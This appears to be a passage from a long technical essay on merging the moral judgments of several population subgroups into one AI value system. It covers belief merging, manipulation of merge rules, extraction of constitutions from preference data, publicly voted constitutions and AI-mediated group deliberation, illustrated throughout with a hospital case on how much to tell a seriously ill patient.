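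The contradiction also can't arise if an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority verdicts are then those of the person in the middle. Our three subgroups can't line up like this, because p would need C at an end, q would need B there and r would need A there.

### Belief merging

Computer scientists developed another approach, belief merging, to combine conflicting databases and expert opinions. *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2017) describes the inputs as one consistent set of statements from each source, plus *integrity constraints*, which are statements the result must satisfy. An *outcome* is a full list of yes and no answers. The merge returns the outcomes that fit the sources best among those that satisfy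 the constraints, and there may be more than one.

Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez set out postulates that a reasonable merge should satisfy. In plain words:

- The result satisfies the constraints, and it is consistent whenever they are.
- If the sources and the constraints are all compatible, the result is everything they state together.
- Rewriting a source or a constraint in logically equivalent words changes nothing.
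- When two sources both satisfy the constraints, the result is compatible with both of them or with neither.
- If two collections of sources, merged separately, have some best outcomes in common, merging all the sources together returns exactly those outcomes.
- If a new constraint rules out some of the best outcomes but not all of them, the rest become the new result.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez proved that a merge satisfies these postulates only if it ranks all the outcomes for each collection of sources, with ties allowed, and returns the highest-ranked permitted ones. The ranking must meet conditions that match the postulates, including two that resemble the Pareto condition. Because the outcomes are ranked, there are no cycles. The last postulate also ensures part of coherence, because removing options that the merge didn't choose doesn't change its choice.

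Belief merging avoids the List-Pettit theorem by giving up systematicity, and an example from Everaere and colleagues shows why that is reasonable. Suppose six advisers consider five promises and the claim that a hospital can't keep all five. In one case, all six accept the claim, four accept the first promise and five accept each of the others. The majority verdicts conflict, so it is sensible to drop the first promise, which has the least support. In another case, four advisers accept every promise and deny the claim, while the other two reject every promise and accept the claim. The majority verdicts are now consistent, so the hospital should make all five promises. The first promise has the same four supporters in both cases, but the right verdict on it depends on the other statements.

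### Choosing the closest outcome

Most of these methods rank outcomes by their distance from the sources. The *Hamming distance* between two sets of verdicts is the number of statements on which they differ. A *majority operator* can add up each outcome's distances to all the sources and choose the outcome with the smallest total. An *arbitration operator* protects the worst-served source. One such operator, GMax, compares the outcomes' largest distances first, then their second largest, and so on.

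Only four outcomes in the hospital satisfy the constraint that r holds exactly when p and q do:

| p, q, r | Distance to A | To B | To C | Total | Total weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.2 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.3 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.8 |

If each subgroup counts equally, the first three outcomes tie with a total distance of 4. They also tie under GMax, because each has distances of 2, 2 and 0. When the distances are weighted by population share, A's verdicts win with a total of 1.2, against 1.3 for the next-best outcome. The assistant therefore tells the patient everything, although 60% of people think it shouldn't.

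The method guarantees a consistent result, but the weights determine which one. With these three sets of verdicts, the largest subgroup's verdicts always have the lowest weighted total. If A shrank to 37% and B grew to 38%, B's verdicts would win with a total of 1.24, against 1.26 for A's, and the assistant would no longer tell her everything.

The constraint keeps the contradiction out. *Morphologic for knowledge dynamics* (Bloch, Lang and colleagues, 2018) describes merging as widening every source's position until all of them overlap. If we widen each subgroup's position to include every set of answers that differs from it by one, A, B and C overlap only at "yes, yes, no", the contradictory majority verdict. The constraint forbids that verdict, so we have to widen the positions again, and they then overlap at the three tied outcomes.

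Majority and arbitration operators give different results when one source disagrees with the rest. Suppose three equally weighted subgroups consider whether a leaflet should name the disease, give survival figures and list side effects. Two want all three items and one wants none. The majority operator includes everything, so the leaflet differs from the subgroups' wishes on 0, 0 and 3 items. GMax, an arbitration operator, leaves out one item, which changes the distances to 1, 1 and 2, but it doesn't determine which one. The same trade-off occurs in the least-distance merging of numerical value systems, but merging statements can produce a leaflet that no subgroup asked for.

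A simpler method pools all the sources' statements and keeps the largest sets that are free of contradiction. It ignores how many sources support a statement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three of four medical experts think a vaccine works for people over 65 and one thinks it doesn't. This method leaves the question open, while a majority operator would conclude that the vaccine works.

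### The choice of statements

Adding a question to a vote can change the result, even when its answer already follows from the answers to the earlier questions. Everaere and colleagues give an example with four sources, which we can apply to the leaflet. Suppose the leaflet can include survival figures, side effects, both or neither, and four equal subgroups each favour a different version. If the developer asks about only three versions, 75% reject each of them, and the fourth wins by elimination even though only one subgroup favours it. If the developer also asks about the fourth, 75% reject that too, and the majority verdicts are contradictory.

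Merging the sources before asking the questions avoids this problem. All four versions then tie, however many questions the developer asks. But a merge that uses Hamming distance still depends on which statements the developer counts when measuring the distance. In the diagnosis example, r follows from p and q, so the developer could leave it out of the count. She could also count it twice, as "hold nothing back" and "answer every question in full", if all the subgroups treat the two as equivalent. The weighted totals are then:

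| p, q, r | r not counted | r counted once | r counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| yes, no, no | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| no, yes, no | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| no, no, no | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Counting r twice makes B's verdicts win, and the assistant stops telling the patient everything. The postulate about equivalent wording doesn't prevent this, because it applies to different wordings within one fixed vocabulary. Leaving r out gives the same answer as premise-based voting, and each extra count of r moves the method closer to a vote on the conclusion. Someone has to decide how much weight to give each statement, as well as each subgroup.

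### Who sets the constraints

In court, the law determines how the judges' findings lead to a verdict. List and Pettit mention other outside authorities, such as a trust's instructions or an association's charter. An AI developer who merges the values of people in several countries has no comparable authority to consult on moral questions.

Even the constraint in the hospital example contains a moral claim. The meanings of the statements imply that r holds if p and q do, but it is a substantive view that r holds only if they do, since this rules out telling the patient everything for any other reason, such as kindness. A subgroup that answered "yes, no, yes" could take part in the merge, but the merge could never return its verdicts.

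A constraint can also change the merged system's principles. Suppose the hospital forbids the assistant from telling any patient everything, and the developer enters "not r" as a constraint. The best remaining outcome is "yes, no, no", with a total of 1.3. This outcome includes a "no" to the principle that patients who can decide have a claim to hear everything, although 65% of people accept that principle. It would be better to merge the subgroups' views first and then impose the prohibition as a limit on what the assistant does. The record would then show that the rule conflicts with the merged values.

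Established facts make better constraints. Whether this patient can decide for herself is largely a medical question, and the share of the population that thinks she can is poor evidence about it. If a doctor finds that she can, p becomes a constraint and r holds exactly when q does. The dilemma then disappears, since 65% accept q and C rejected r only because it thought she couldn't decide. Some apparent conflicts of values will likewise turn out to be disagreements about facts, and a developer should look for these before weighting anyone's verdicts.

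### When a source can gain by lying

Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2011), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, studied when a source can get a better result by misreporting its views. They measured the source's satisfaction in three ways: whether the result is compatible with its true views, whether the result implies them, and what share of the returned outcomes it accepts.

Under the operator that adds up distances, lying can't help a source on any of the three measures if its true views single out one outcome, as each subgroup's do in the hospital. A false report adds some distance to the source's true outcome and at most that much to any rival. So lying never puts the true outcome ahead of a rival that would have matched or beaten it under an honest report. Everaere and colleagues count all sources equally, but the argument also works when the distances are weighted by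 population share.

The guarantee fails for sources that would accept several outcomes. In the paper's example, three friends plan a holiday. Marie would be happy with a short break at home or in the mountains, or a long one visiting both the sea and the mountains. If all three are honest, the merge returns three plans, including a long holiday at the seaside only, which she doesn't want. By hiding that she would accept the long trip, she removes the seaside plan and leaves only the two short ones.

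GMax is easier to manipulate, even with two sources that each accept a single outcome. Suppose one subgroup wants all three items in the leaflet and another wants only the side effects. GMax then returns two compromises, each with the side effects and one other item. If the second subgroup pretends to want nothing in the leaflet, six outcomes tie, including the one it actually wants. Everaere and colleagues explain that arbitration operators such as GMax are designed to stay close to every source, so a small change in one report can change the whole result.

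However, none of the three measures counts partial success, and a subgroup may care much more about the decision than about the reasons for it. In the diagnosis example, B can falsely reject p and report "no, no, no". C's verdicts then win with a weighted total of 1.15, and the assistant doesn't tell the patient everything. B gets the decision it wanted, but the merged result now includes a judgment B doesn't believe, that the patient can't decide for herself. The same lie works under premise-based voting, because support for p falls to 40%. When Everaere and colleagues measured satisfaction by how close the result comes to a source's true views, none of the operators they tested was safe from manipulation, even with two sources that each accept only one outcome.

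### Rules with exceptions

Moral and professional rules often have the form "do this unless that". They are harder to merge than plain statements because adding a rule can cancel a conclusion that used to follow. *A General Approach to Belief Change in Answer Set Programming* (Delgrande, Schaub and colleagues, 2009) extends merging to programs made of such rules. One of its two merging operators treats a designated program as the constraints and chooses, from the interpretations they permit, those closest to the other programs.

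Delgrande and colleagues compare programs by a description that captures both the verdicts they give now and how they behave when someone adds further rules, because programs that agree now can disagree after the same rule is added to each. Suppose one hospital's rule is that the doctor or the family tells the patient. Another's rules are that the doctor tells her unless the family does, and that the family tells her unless the doctor does. Both hospitals' rules leave the same two possibilities, that the doctor tells her or that the family does. Now add to each the rule that if either of them tells her, the other must too. Both then tell her at the first hospital, but the second hospital's rules no longer give any answer, because if both told her, neither "unless" rule would apply and each would be telling her only because the other was.

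### What a developer would need

Reward models don't contain the statements that these methods combine. A's scores of 10, 5 and 0 rank Tell first, but they don't include a judgment on whether the patient can decide for herself. A developer could train a language model on A's data and ask it about p, q and r. But its answers might contradict one another, and the distance-based operators require each source to be consistent.

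Surveying A's members and recording the majority answer to each question has the same weakness, because the discursive dilemma can also occur within a subgroup. If A, B and C were factions within one country, the survey would give the contradictory set "yes, yes, no" as that country's answers. The developer would have to collect each member's full set of answers and merge those first.

Yes-or-no questions also miss conditional views. Suppose one subgroup holds that patients who aren't in pain can decide for themselves, and another holds that patients in pain can. Neither has a view on whether patients in general can decide, so both would leave that question blank. Merging their statements gives the answer that all patients can. Everaere and colleagues count this as an advantage of merging over voting on separate questions. It usually is for factual questions, but a subgroup that has said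 nothing about a moral question may still object to an answer that follows from other people's principles.

Slavkovik notes that combining judgments also takes a lot of computation in general, and the number of possible outcomes doubles with each added independent statement. Thirty statements already allow more than a billion outcomes, so the direct comparison used in the hospital example is practical only for a short list of principles.

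## Extracting shared principles from several value models

Merging judgments requires statements that each subgroup accepts, but reward models output only scores. A developer could try to derive such statements by finding principles that explain each subgroup's choices.

Principles are hard to extract from choices because most choices fit more than one. In the diagnosis example, subgroup A ranks Tell over Ask over Family. Both "give the patient as much information as possible" and "help the patient start planning as soon as possible" would explain this ranking. But if a scan also shows an old, harmless injury, the first principle requires the assistant to mention it and the second doesn't.

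*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) explains that past cases can support several rules equally well, and a judge then chooses between them on grounds such as justice or policy. Extracting principles from people's choices requires a similar decision, even if software makes it.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, and the developer trains a system on those judgments. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process. They start with people's choices and look for the constitution $c$ that best reproduces them:

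$$\max_c\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with } |c| \le n$$

Here $p_o$ is the original set of choices, $p_M(c)$ is the set that a language model $M$ makes when it follows $c$, and $n$ is the largest number of principles allowed. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Show a language model two responses and the one a person chose, and ask it for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Repeat this for many pairs.
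2. Group principles with similar meanings into clusters.
3. Keep one principle from each cluster, chosen at random.
4. For every pair and every remaining principle, ask a language model which response the principle supports, or whether it is irrelevant. Compare the answers with people's choices.
5. Discard principles that don't help to predict the choices, or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. Rank the rest by correct predictions minus incorrect ones, and keep the top $n$.

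Running these steps on everyone's choices at once can discard a minority's principles. Suppose people in the diagnosis example compare each pair of options equally often. A principle that reproduces A's ranking correctly predicts 60% of all choices, and one that reproduces B's predicts 57%. One that reproduces C's predicts exactly half, so its correct and incorrect predictions cancel out and step 5 discards it, even though it exactly matches the ranking of a quarter of the population. A developer who wants to represent subgroups should therefore extract a constitution from each one separately.

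Findeis and colleagues tried this with two groups from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models. Each group consisted of people born in one region. The first group ranked the model Mistral-7B higher than other participants did, and the second ranked Llama-2-7B lower. The first group's constitutions favoured concise responses, while the second's often favoured more detailed descriptions. Each constitution helped a language model predict the choices of the group it came from but worked poorly for the other group.

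This is weak evidence about the groups' values. In all 30 of the first group's pairs, the chosen response came from Mistral-7B, and in all 80 of the second group's pairs, the rejected response came from Llama-2-7B. A principle could therefore succeed just by describing how one of those models writes. The team also had too few pairs to set any aside for testing, so it tested the constitutions on the same choices that had produced them.

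A test on AlpacaEval, a set of human judgments about responses to instructions, did use separate data, with 65 pairs for extracting constitutions and another 65 for testing them. The constitutions made little difference at first, because GPT-4o already agreed with most of the choices. When all the choices were reversed, GPT-4o matched 27% of them without a constitution and 66% with one. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions. So the method can recover principles that a model wouldn't follow by default, but the model applying them has to be capable enough.

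A principle can also fit people's choices without being one they would endorse. The principle "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" was relevant to 97% of the PRISM choices and correctly predicted 58% of those. Presumably nobody wants needless length, and people may have picked longer responses because they contained more information. Findeis and colleagues stress that their method can't show why anyone made a choice.

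### One constitution, several verdicts

A list of principles doesn't determine what to do when they conflict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters. It separates the work into three roles: a *discoverer* proposes principles, an *annotator* works out which response each principle supports, and an *executor* combines those answers into a verdict.

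The executor can be a language model that reads the whole constitution and picks a response, or it can be a simple rule. For example, a majority vote picks the response that more principles support, while a priority rule follows the most accurate principle that applies. Suppose a constitution for the hospital contains three principles, each reproducing one subgroup's ranking. A majority vote produces the familiar cycle. A priority rule gives Tell if A's principle comes first and Ask if B's does.

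Clifford and colleagues tested constitutions of 30 principles on three datasets with six language models. They also tried a refined method, ICAI+. It tests each candidate principle on a small sample and discards those that rarely apply or often fail. If a principle is only moderately accurate, typically between 55% and 65%, the discoverer sees examples of its successes and failures and rewrites it. The averages were:

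| | Original method | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back choices that a language-model executor predicted | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Held-back choices that a majority vote predicted | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between those two executors | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Agreement between different annotators on which response a principle supports | 72.2% | 73.0% |

With the original method, changing only the executor changed about a quarter of the verdicts. Some of the disagreement between annotators is noise, since one model's verdicts matched only 80.5% of the time when it was given the same principle twice. But verdicts from different models matched less often than that, so the models also seem to interpret the same words differently.

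The rewritten principles often contain conditions. The original method produced principles such as preferring bullet points for clarity, while ICAI+ produced one that favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". An exception like this settles a case that would otherwise be left to the executor, which may be why the two executors agreed more often. But a rewrite can also add a condition that adds no content, as in a principle that favours accurate instructions unless correctness is the main concern, in which case it favours accuracy.

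Conditions can't always replace judgment, either. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions leading to a verdict, needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among an odd number $d$ of principles. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 endpoints, while a strict order of priority among the same principles needs only 59. So if people weigh many considerations against one another, nobody could write out their decision rule as a readable list of exceptions.

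Very different constitutions can also fit the same choices. Clifford and colleagues ran the original method on PRISM with two discoverers. DeepSeek v3.1's constitution favoured understanding the user's concern and attending to relationships, while GPT-4o mini's favoured inviting further discussion and giving practical cash-flow advice. The two constitutions predicted 65.7% and 66.0% of the held-back choices, respectively. A developer would therefore have no basis in the data for publishing one rather than the other as "the values of PRISM's participants".

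Low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the principles are bad. In the diagnosis example, no consistent ranking of the three options can predict more than 60% of the pooled choices, because the subgroups disagree. The PRISM figures may partly reflect a similar limit.

### Using people's reasons

Asking people why they made a choice can rule out some explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks the user to rephrase in English, and a longer one politely asks what the two words mean. The annotator chose the longer response. A language model might infer that the annotator prefers detail, but the annotator wrote that the shorter response seemed snarky and dismissive.

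Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI) uses two kinds of text. The first is the reasons annotators gave for choosing between responses in HelpSteer2, a dataset of judgments about ordinary requests. The second is PRISM participants' descriptions of how AI should behave, which they wrote before talking to any of the models. Those descriptions cover matters that rarely come up in ordinary use. For example, words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the descriptions but only 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons.

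GCAI rewrites each text as one or more principles, clusters them, and summarises the most central principles in each cluster. It scores principles from HelpSteer2 by how well they predict choices. It scores those from PRISM by how similar the statements in a cluster are, as a rough substitute for consensus. This seems a poor substitute to me, because ten people who phrase a controversial demand the same way would form a tight cluster. The final constitution takes half its principles from each source.

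Bell and colleagues compared a ten-principle GCAI constitution with one of the same length from Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI). They recruited 101 people online. Of these, 51 compared the two constitutions as wholes:

| Question | Preferred GCAI | Preferred ICAI | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Governing AI for the US population | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
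| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

When the other 50 people rated single principles without seeing the full lists, the advantage disappeared. ICAI's principles scored slightly higher on all nine questions, most clearly on fairness, with 4.33 out of 5 against 4.08.

The overlap among the principles in ICAI's constitution may explain this. All ten are slightly different requests for clear, detailed and relevant answers, so although each is sensible, together they cover little. GCAI's constitution also covers harm, bias and respect. Selecting principles one at a time can therefore produce a poor constitution even if people like every principle in it.

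The comparison doesn't show that asking for reasons made the difference, because GCAI's constitution drew on the PRISM statements as well as HelpSteer2, while ICAI's used only HelpSteer2 choices. All 70 written answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured GCAI, so participants may mainly have been responding to topics that came from PRISM. When participants answered questions about what a diverse community could accept, they were also judging on behalf of other people, so their answers don't show that groups with conflicting values would accept the result.

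Bell and colleagues trained a copy of Mistral-7B on each constitution and gave both copies 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the GCAI model's responses and 37% of the ICAI model's. This suggests the wording of a constitution can affect behaviour on such prompts, though the researchers classified the responses themselves.

The GCAI paper describes the method's output as a candidate constitution, which the people it affects still need to discuss and ratify. The method's scores can't serve as votes, because those people have never seen the principles being scored.

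### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, put principles to a vote among 1,002 US adults chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform for large group discussions, to vote on statements about how an AI chatbot should behave. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive material, 275 statements remained.

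Polis then sorted participants into two opinion groups according to their votes. The paper gives their sizes as 708 and 386, which add up to more than the number of participants. The researchers scored each statement $s$ by its *group-aware consensus*:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The score is the product of the estimated share of each group that agrees. With two groups, if 90% of each agree, the score is 0.81. If 95% of one and 50% of the other agree, it is 0.475. Each group counts equally whatever its size, so a large group can't outvote a small one.

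The team kept the highest-scoring statements until they contained 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution the AI company Anthropic was using for its Claude models. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, so each statement kept had the agreement of at least 72.3% of each group. The team then merged similar statements by hand and rewrote them as instructions.

This procedure finds common ground by leaving out whatever divides the groups. The initial statements included one that puts the common good above individual rights and one that puts individual liberty above collective welfare. If one group accepted such a statement and the other rejected it, it would score low no matter how important it was to them. The lowest score for any statement was 0.04, so at most a fifth of one group agreed with it.

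As with other merges that count each group once, splitting a group can change the result. Suppose all of group A and 75% of group B accept one statement, while 85% of A and 90% of B accept a second. The second statement leads by 0.765 to 0.750. If A then splits into two halves with identical views, the second statement's score falls to 0.650 while the first's stays at 0.750, so the first leads.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the resulting public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities.

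| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings are Elo scores calculated from people's choices between the models' responses. The difference in harmlessness was only just statistically significant. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, age and race. It matched the political opinions of every US ideological group less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

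None of these tests measured whether the model followed the constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle. It also described earlier work in which a few general principles made a model relatively harmless, while specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour.

Huang and colleagues reported low polarisation and took it as a sign that public input could overcome partisan divides. That may be too optimistic, because people voted on broad statements such as "AI should be respectful". The researchers acknowledge that people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. They left the model to decide trade-offs between conflicting principles.

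### Requirements for a shared principle

These experiments suggest five requirements for principles meant to unify several subgroups:

- **Fit.** The principles predict each subgroup's verdicts when a developer tests the subgroups separately.
- **Generality.** They also predict verdicts in cases that nobody used to write them.
- **No contradiction.** Together with a stated way of combining them, the principles never produce a circular ranking or incompatible verdicts.
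- **Scope.** The wording makes clear when each principle applies and what overrides it, so that different readers reach the same verdict.
- **Acceptance.** Members of each subgroup endorse the principles after seeing what they require in concrete cases.

None of these experiments tests all five. Clifford and colleagues provide useful measures of generality and scope. Huang and colleagues measured acceptance in each opinion group, but their participants voted without seeing examples of the model's behaviour.

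Principles that fit the data better can be more likely to contradict each other. In the diagnosis example, the best consistent ranking predicts 60% of the pooled choices. The three rules "Tell over Ask", "Ask over Family" and "Family over Tell" predict 66.7%, but they form a cycle. A developer who selects principles by accuracy alone would choose the contradictory set, so consistency needs a separate check.

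### Trying to write one for the hospital

The table covers four principles the assistant might follow, each worded to need no further conditions. For each subgroup, it shows how many choices between two options a principle predicts, out of those the principle applies to. The table assumes that the patient would hear the least if her family decided.

| Principle | Option it selects | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
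| Treat the patient with respect and dignity | None | – | – | – |
| Give the patient as much information as possible | Tell | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Let the patient control how much she hears | Ask | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Let the family control how much she hears | Family | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

All three subgroups could accept the first principle, and Huang and colleagues' public constitution contains a very similar one. But A can take respect to mean full disclosure, B letting her set the pace, and C going through her family. Each of the other three principles selects an option and conflicts with at least two subgroups.

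Every pair of options has at least one subgroup on each side, so any principle that ranks one option above another, however it is worded, contradicts at least one subgroup. A principle can fit all three subgroups only if it leaves all three pairs undecided.

The remaining possibility is to add conditions that the original question left out, as ICAI+ does. For example:

*If a doctor finds that the patient can decide for herself, ask her whether she wants to hear everything, hear only what she asks about, or leave the matter to her family, and do as she says. If she can't decide, let her family decide.*

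This principle is much more precise and may reduce the conflict. B lets the patient choose how much to hear, so it is probably compatible with the principle. The principle would satisfy A whenever the patient wanted full disclosure, but it would allow silence when she didn't. It would follow C when the patient couldn't decide. If C's objection rests on seriously ill patients usually being unable to make such decisions, a doctor's assessment might resolve it. If C gives families authority even when patients are capable, the conflict would remain.

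We can't tell from the original scores whether these guesses are right. B gave Tell a score of 1 out of 10, but it might score it much higher for a patient who had asked to hear everything. To find out, the developer would have to describe such patients to each subgroup, collect new verdicts, and keep some back for testing. The principle also needs a clearer scope, because it doesn't cover a patient who answers "whatever you think best", or one with an infectious disease that her relatives need to know about.

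A vote that rewards only agreement would still tend to favour the vague principle. Suppose 95% of each subgroup accept "treat the patient with respect and dignity", while 70% of A, 95% of B and 40% of C accept the conditional principle. The two principles' group-aware consensus scores are 0.86 and 0.27. Only the first would pass Huang and colleagues' threshold, although it gives the assistant no guidance on what to tell her.

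A developer could score decisiveness separately by giving readers from all three subgroups each principle and a set of disputed cases, then recording how often they agree on what the principle requires, whether or not they like the answer. The respect principle would probably score low, since each subgroup would read its own view into it. The conditional principle should score high, even among members of C who reject it. Nobody appears to have run this test with real subgroups, but it would keep a developer from assuming that subgroups who accept the same wording would also decide cases the same way.

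One conflict remains however detailed the conditional principle is. A capable patient asks to hear everything, and her family asks the assistant to say nothing. Wording that favors the patient overrules C, and wording that favors the family overrules A and B. If the wording leaves the case open so that everyone can agree to it, the assistant has to use its own discretion.

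## Resolving conflicts by having groups reconsider

Every merge rule so far treats the subgroups' views as fixed. A developer could instead ask people to reconsider their views, then learn new value models from the revised views and merge those. This might settle the case in which a capable patient wants to hear everything and her family wants her told nothing, which no shared principle could resolve for all three subgroups.

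### What the conflict is about

Reconsidering helps with some disagreements more than others. Suppose two subgroups discuss whether the hospital's assistant should tell patients everything.

| Source of conflict | Example | What reconsidering can do |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | One expects most patients to cope well with the news, and the other doesn't | Evidence can end the conflict if both sides trust it |
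| Meaning | By "respect", one means answering her questions and the other means deferring to her family | Discussion can show that one word covers two values, which they may still weigh differently |
| Scope | One has alert patients in mind, and the other has confused ones | Stating when each rule applies can end the conflict |
| Weight | Both value honesty and comfort, but one puts honesty first | People may change their minds, but neither side has a mistake to correct |

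Klingefjord (2024), in the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, points out that a word like "freedom" can hide conflicts over scope as well as meaning, because it doesn't specify when or how it applies.

People can also understand each other perfectly and still disagree. Political scientists call this understanding *meta-consensus*. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, describes it as a shared view of how the relevant considerations bear on the options. The Deliberative Reason Index measures it. Participants rate statements about an issue and rank the possible policies, and researchers then calculate, for every pair of people, how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their rankings do:

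$$\mathrm{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)}\big|\rho(C_i,C_j) - \rho(P_i,P_j)\big|$$

Here $C_i$ is person $i$'s ratings, $P_i$ is her ranking, $\rho$ is the correlation and $n_p$ is the number of pairs. Two people have a gap of zero when their ratings correlate as strongly as their rankings, whether both correlations are 0.8 or −0.6. If the gaps among three people are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, the index is 0.6. The index can reach its maximum of 1 while people still want different things, so a hospital could learn exactly why its subgroups disagree and still not know what to tell the patient.

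### The Habermas Machine

The best-tested tool for this kind of discussion comes from Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK, usually in groups of five, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each round took about 15 minutes:

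1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model turns the opinions into 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A personalised reward model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and the Schulze voting rule picks a winner from the predictions. Repeating this produces four statements.
4. People rank the four, and the same rule picks the group's statement.
5. Each person privately criticises it. The system writes revised statements, and people vote again.
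6. People choose between the original winner and the revised one.

In 75 further groups, the researchers compared the machine with a human mediator, a randomly chosen member who received some training and was promised a bonus for statements the group preferred. People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, and this comparison had no round of criticism. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

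People preferred the statement revised after criticism to the original 64% to 68% of the time. In a separate test, people ranked revisions that used their critiques above ones that ignored them, so the preference didn't come only from people having put in more effort.

To see whether people changed their positions, Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question. A group split four to one has a gap of 60 percentage points. The average gap grew by about 8 points, roughly equivalent to one person switching to the majority in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people rated one another's opinions without a mediator, the gap didn't change.

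People preferred the group's statement more often than they reported a change of mind. In 66.6% of rounds, they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of their view, but in 60.3% they said their view hadn't changed. The researchers acknowledge that someone may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process without fully agreeing with it.

The minority kept some influence. Minorities made up 29% of groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, based on a measure of where each text falls between agreeing and disagreeing. Opinions still shifted towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

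The team also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them there was some evidence of a shift in one direction:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
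| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was weaker for the last three, and views on Brexit didn't move at all.

None of this shows which source of conflict the discussions removed. They probably didn't correct ignorance of facts, because the machine doesn't check facts, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as a tool for people who are already informed. In a later experiment, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected with a chatbot before joining a group of three. When they asked the chatbot for facts, it told them to search for themselves. A developer who suspects a conflict over facts would have to supply the evidence separately.

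### Criticism of the Habermas Machine

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object to the Schulze voting rule because it favours majorities. Minorities had influence on average in the experiments, but nothing guarantees it in a particular group. The paper proposes choosing from the *proportional veto core*, the set of statements that no coalition can block. A coalition can block a statement if the share of alternatives that all its members prefer to it is greater than 100% minus the coalition's share of the voters.

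In the diagnosis example, suppose a language model would write statements in favour of Tell, Ask and Family equally often. Subgroup A, with 40% of people, can block any option to which it prefers more than 60% of the statements. It prefers two thirds of them to Family, so it can block Family. Subgroup B, with 35%, can block Tell in the same way. Subgroup C, with 25%, would need to prefer more than 75%, so it can't block Ask. A and C both prefer Tell to Ask, but together they would need to prefer more than 35% of the statements, and Tell makes up only 33%. Ask is the only option left. The Schulze rule would choose Tell, because in a cycle of three it ignores the narrowest majority.

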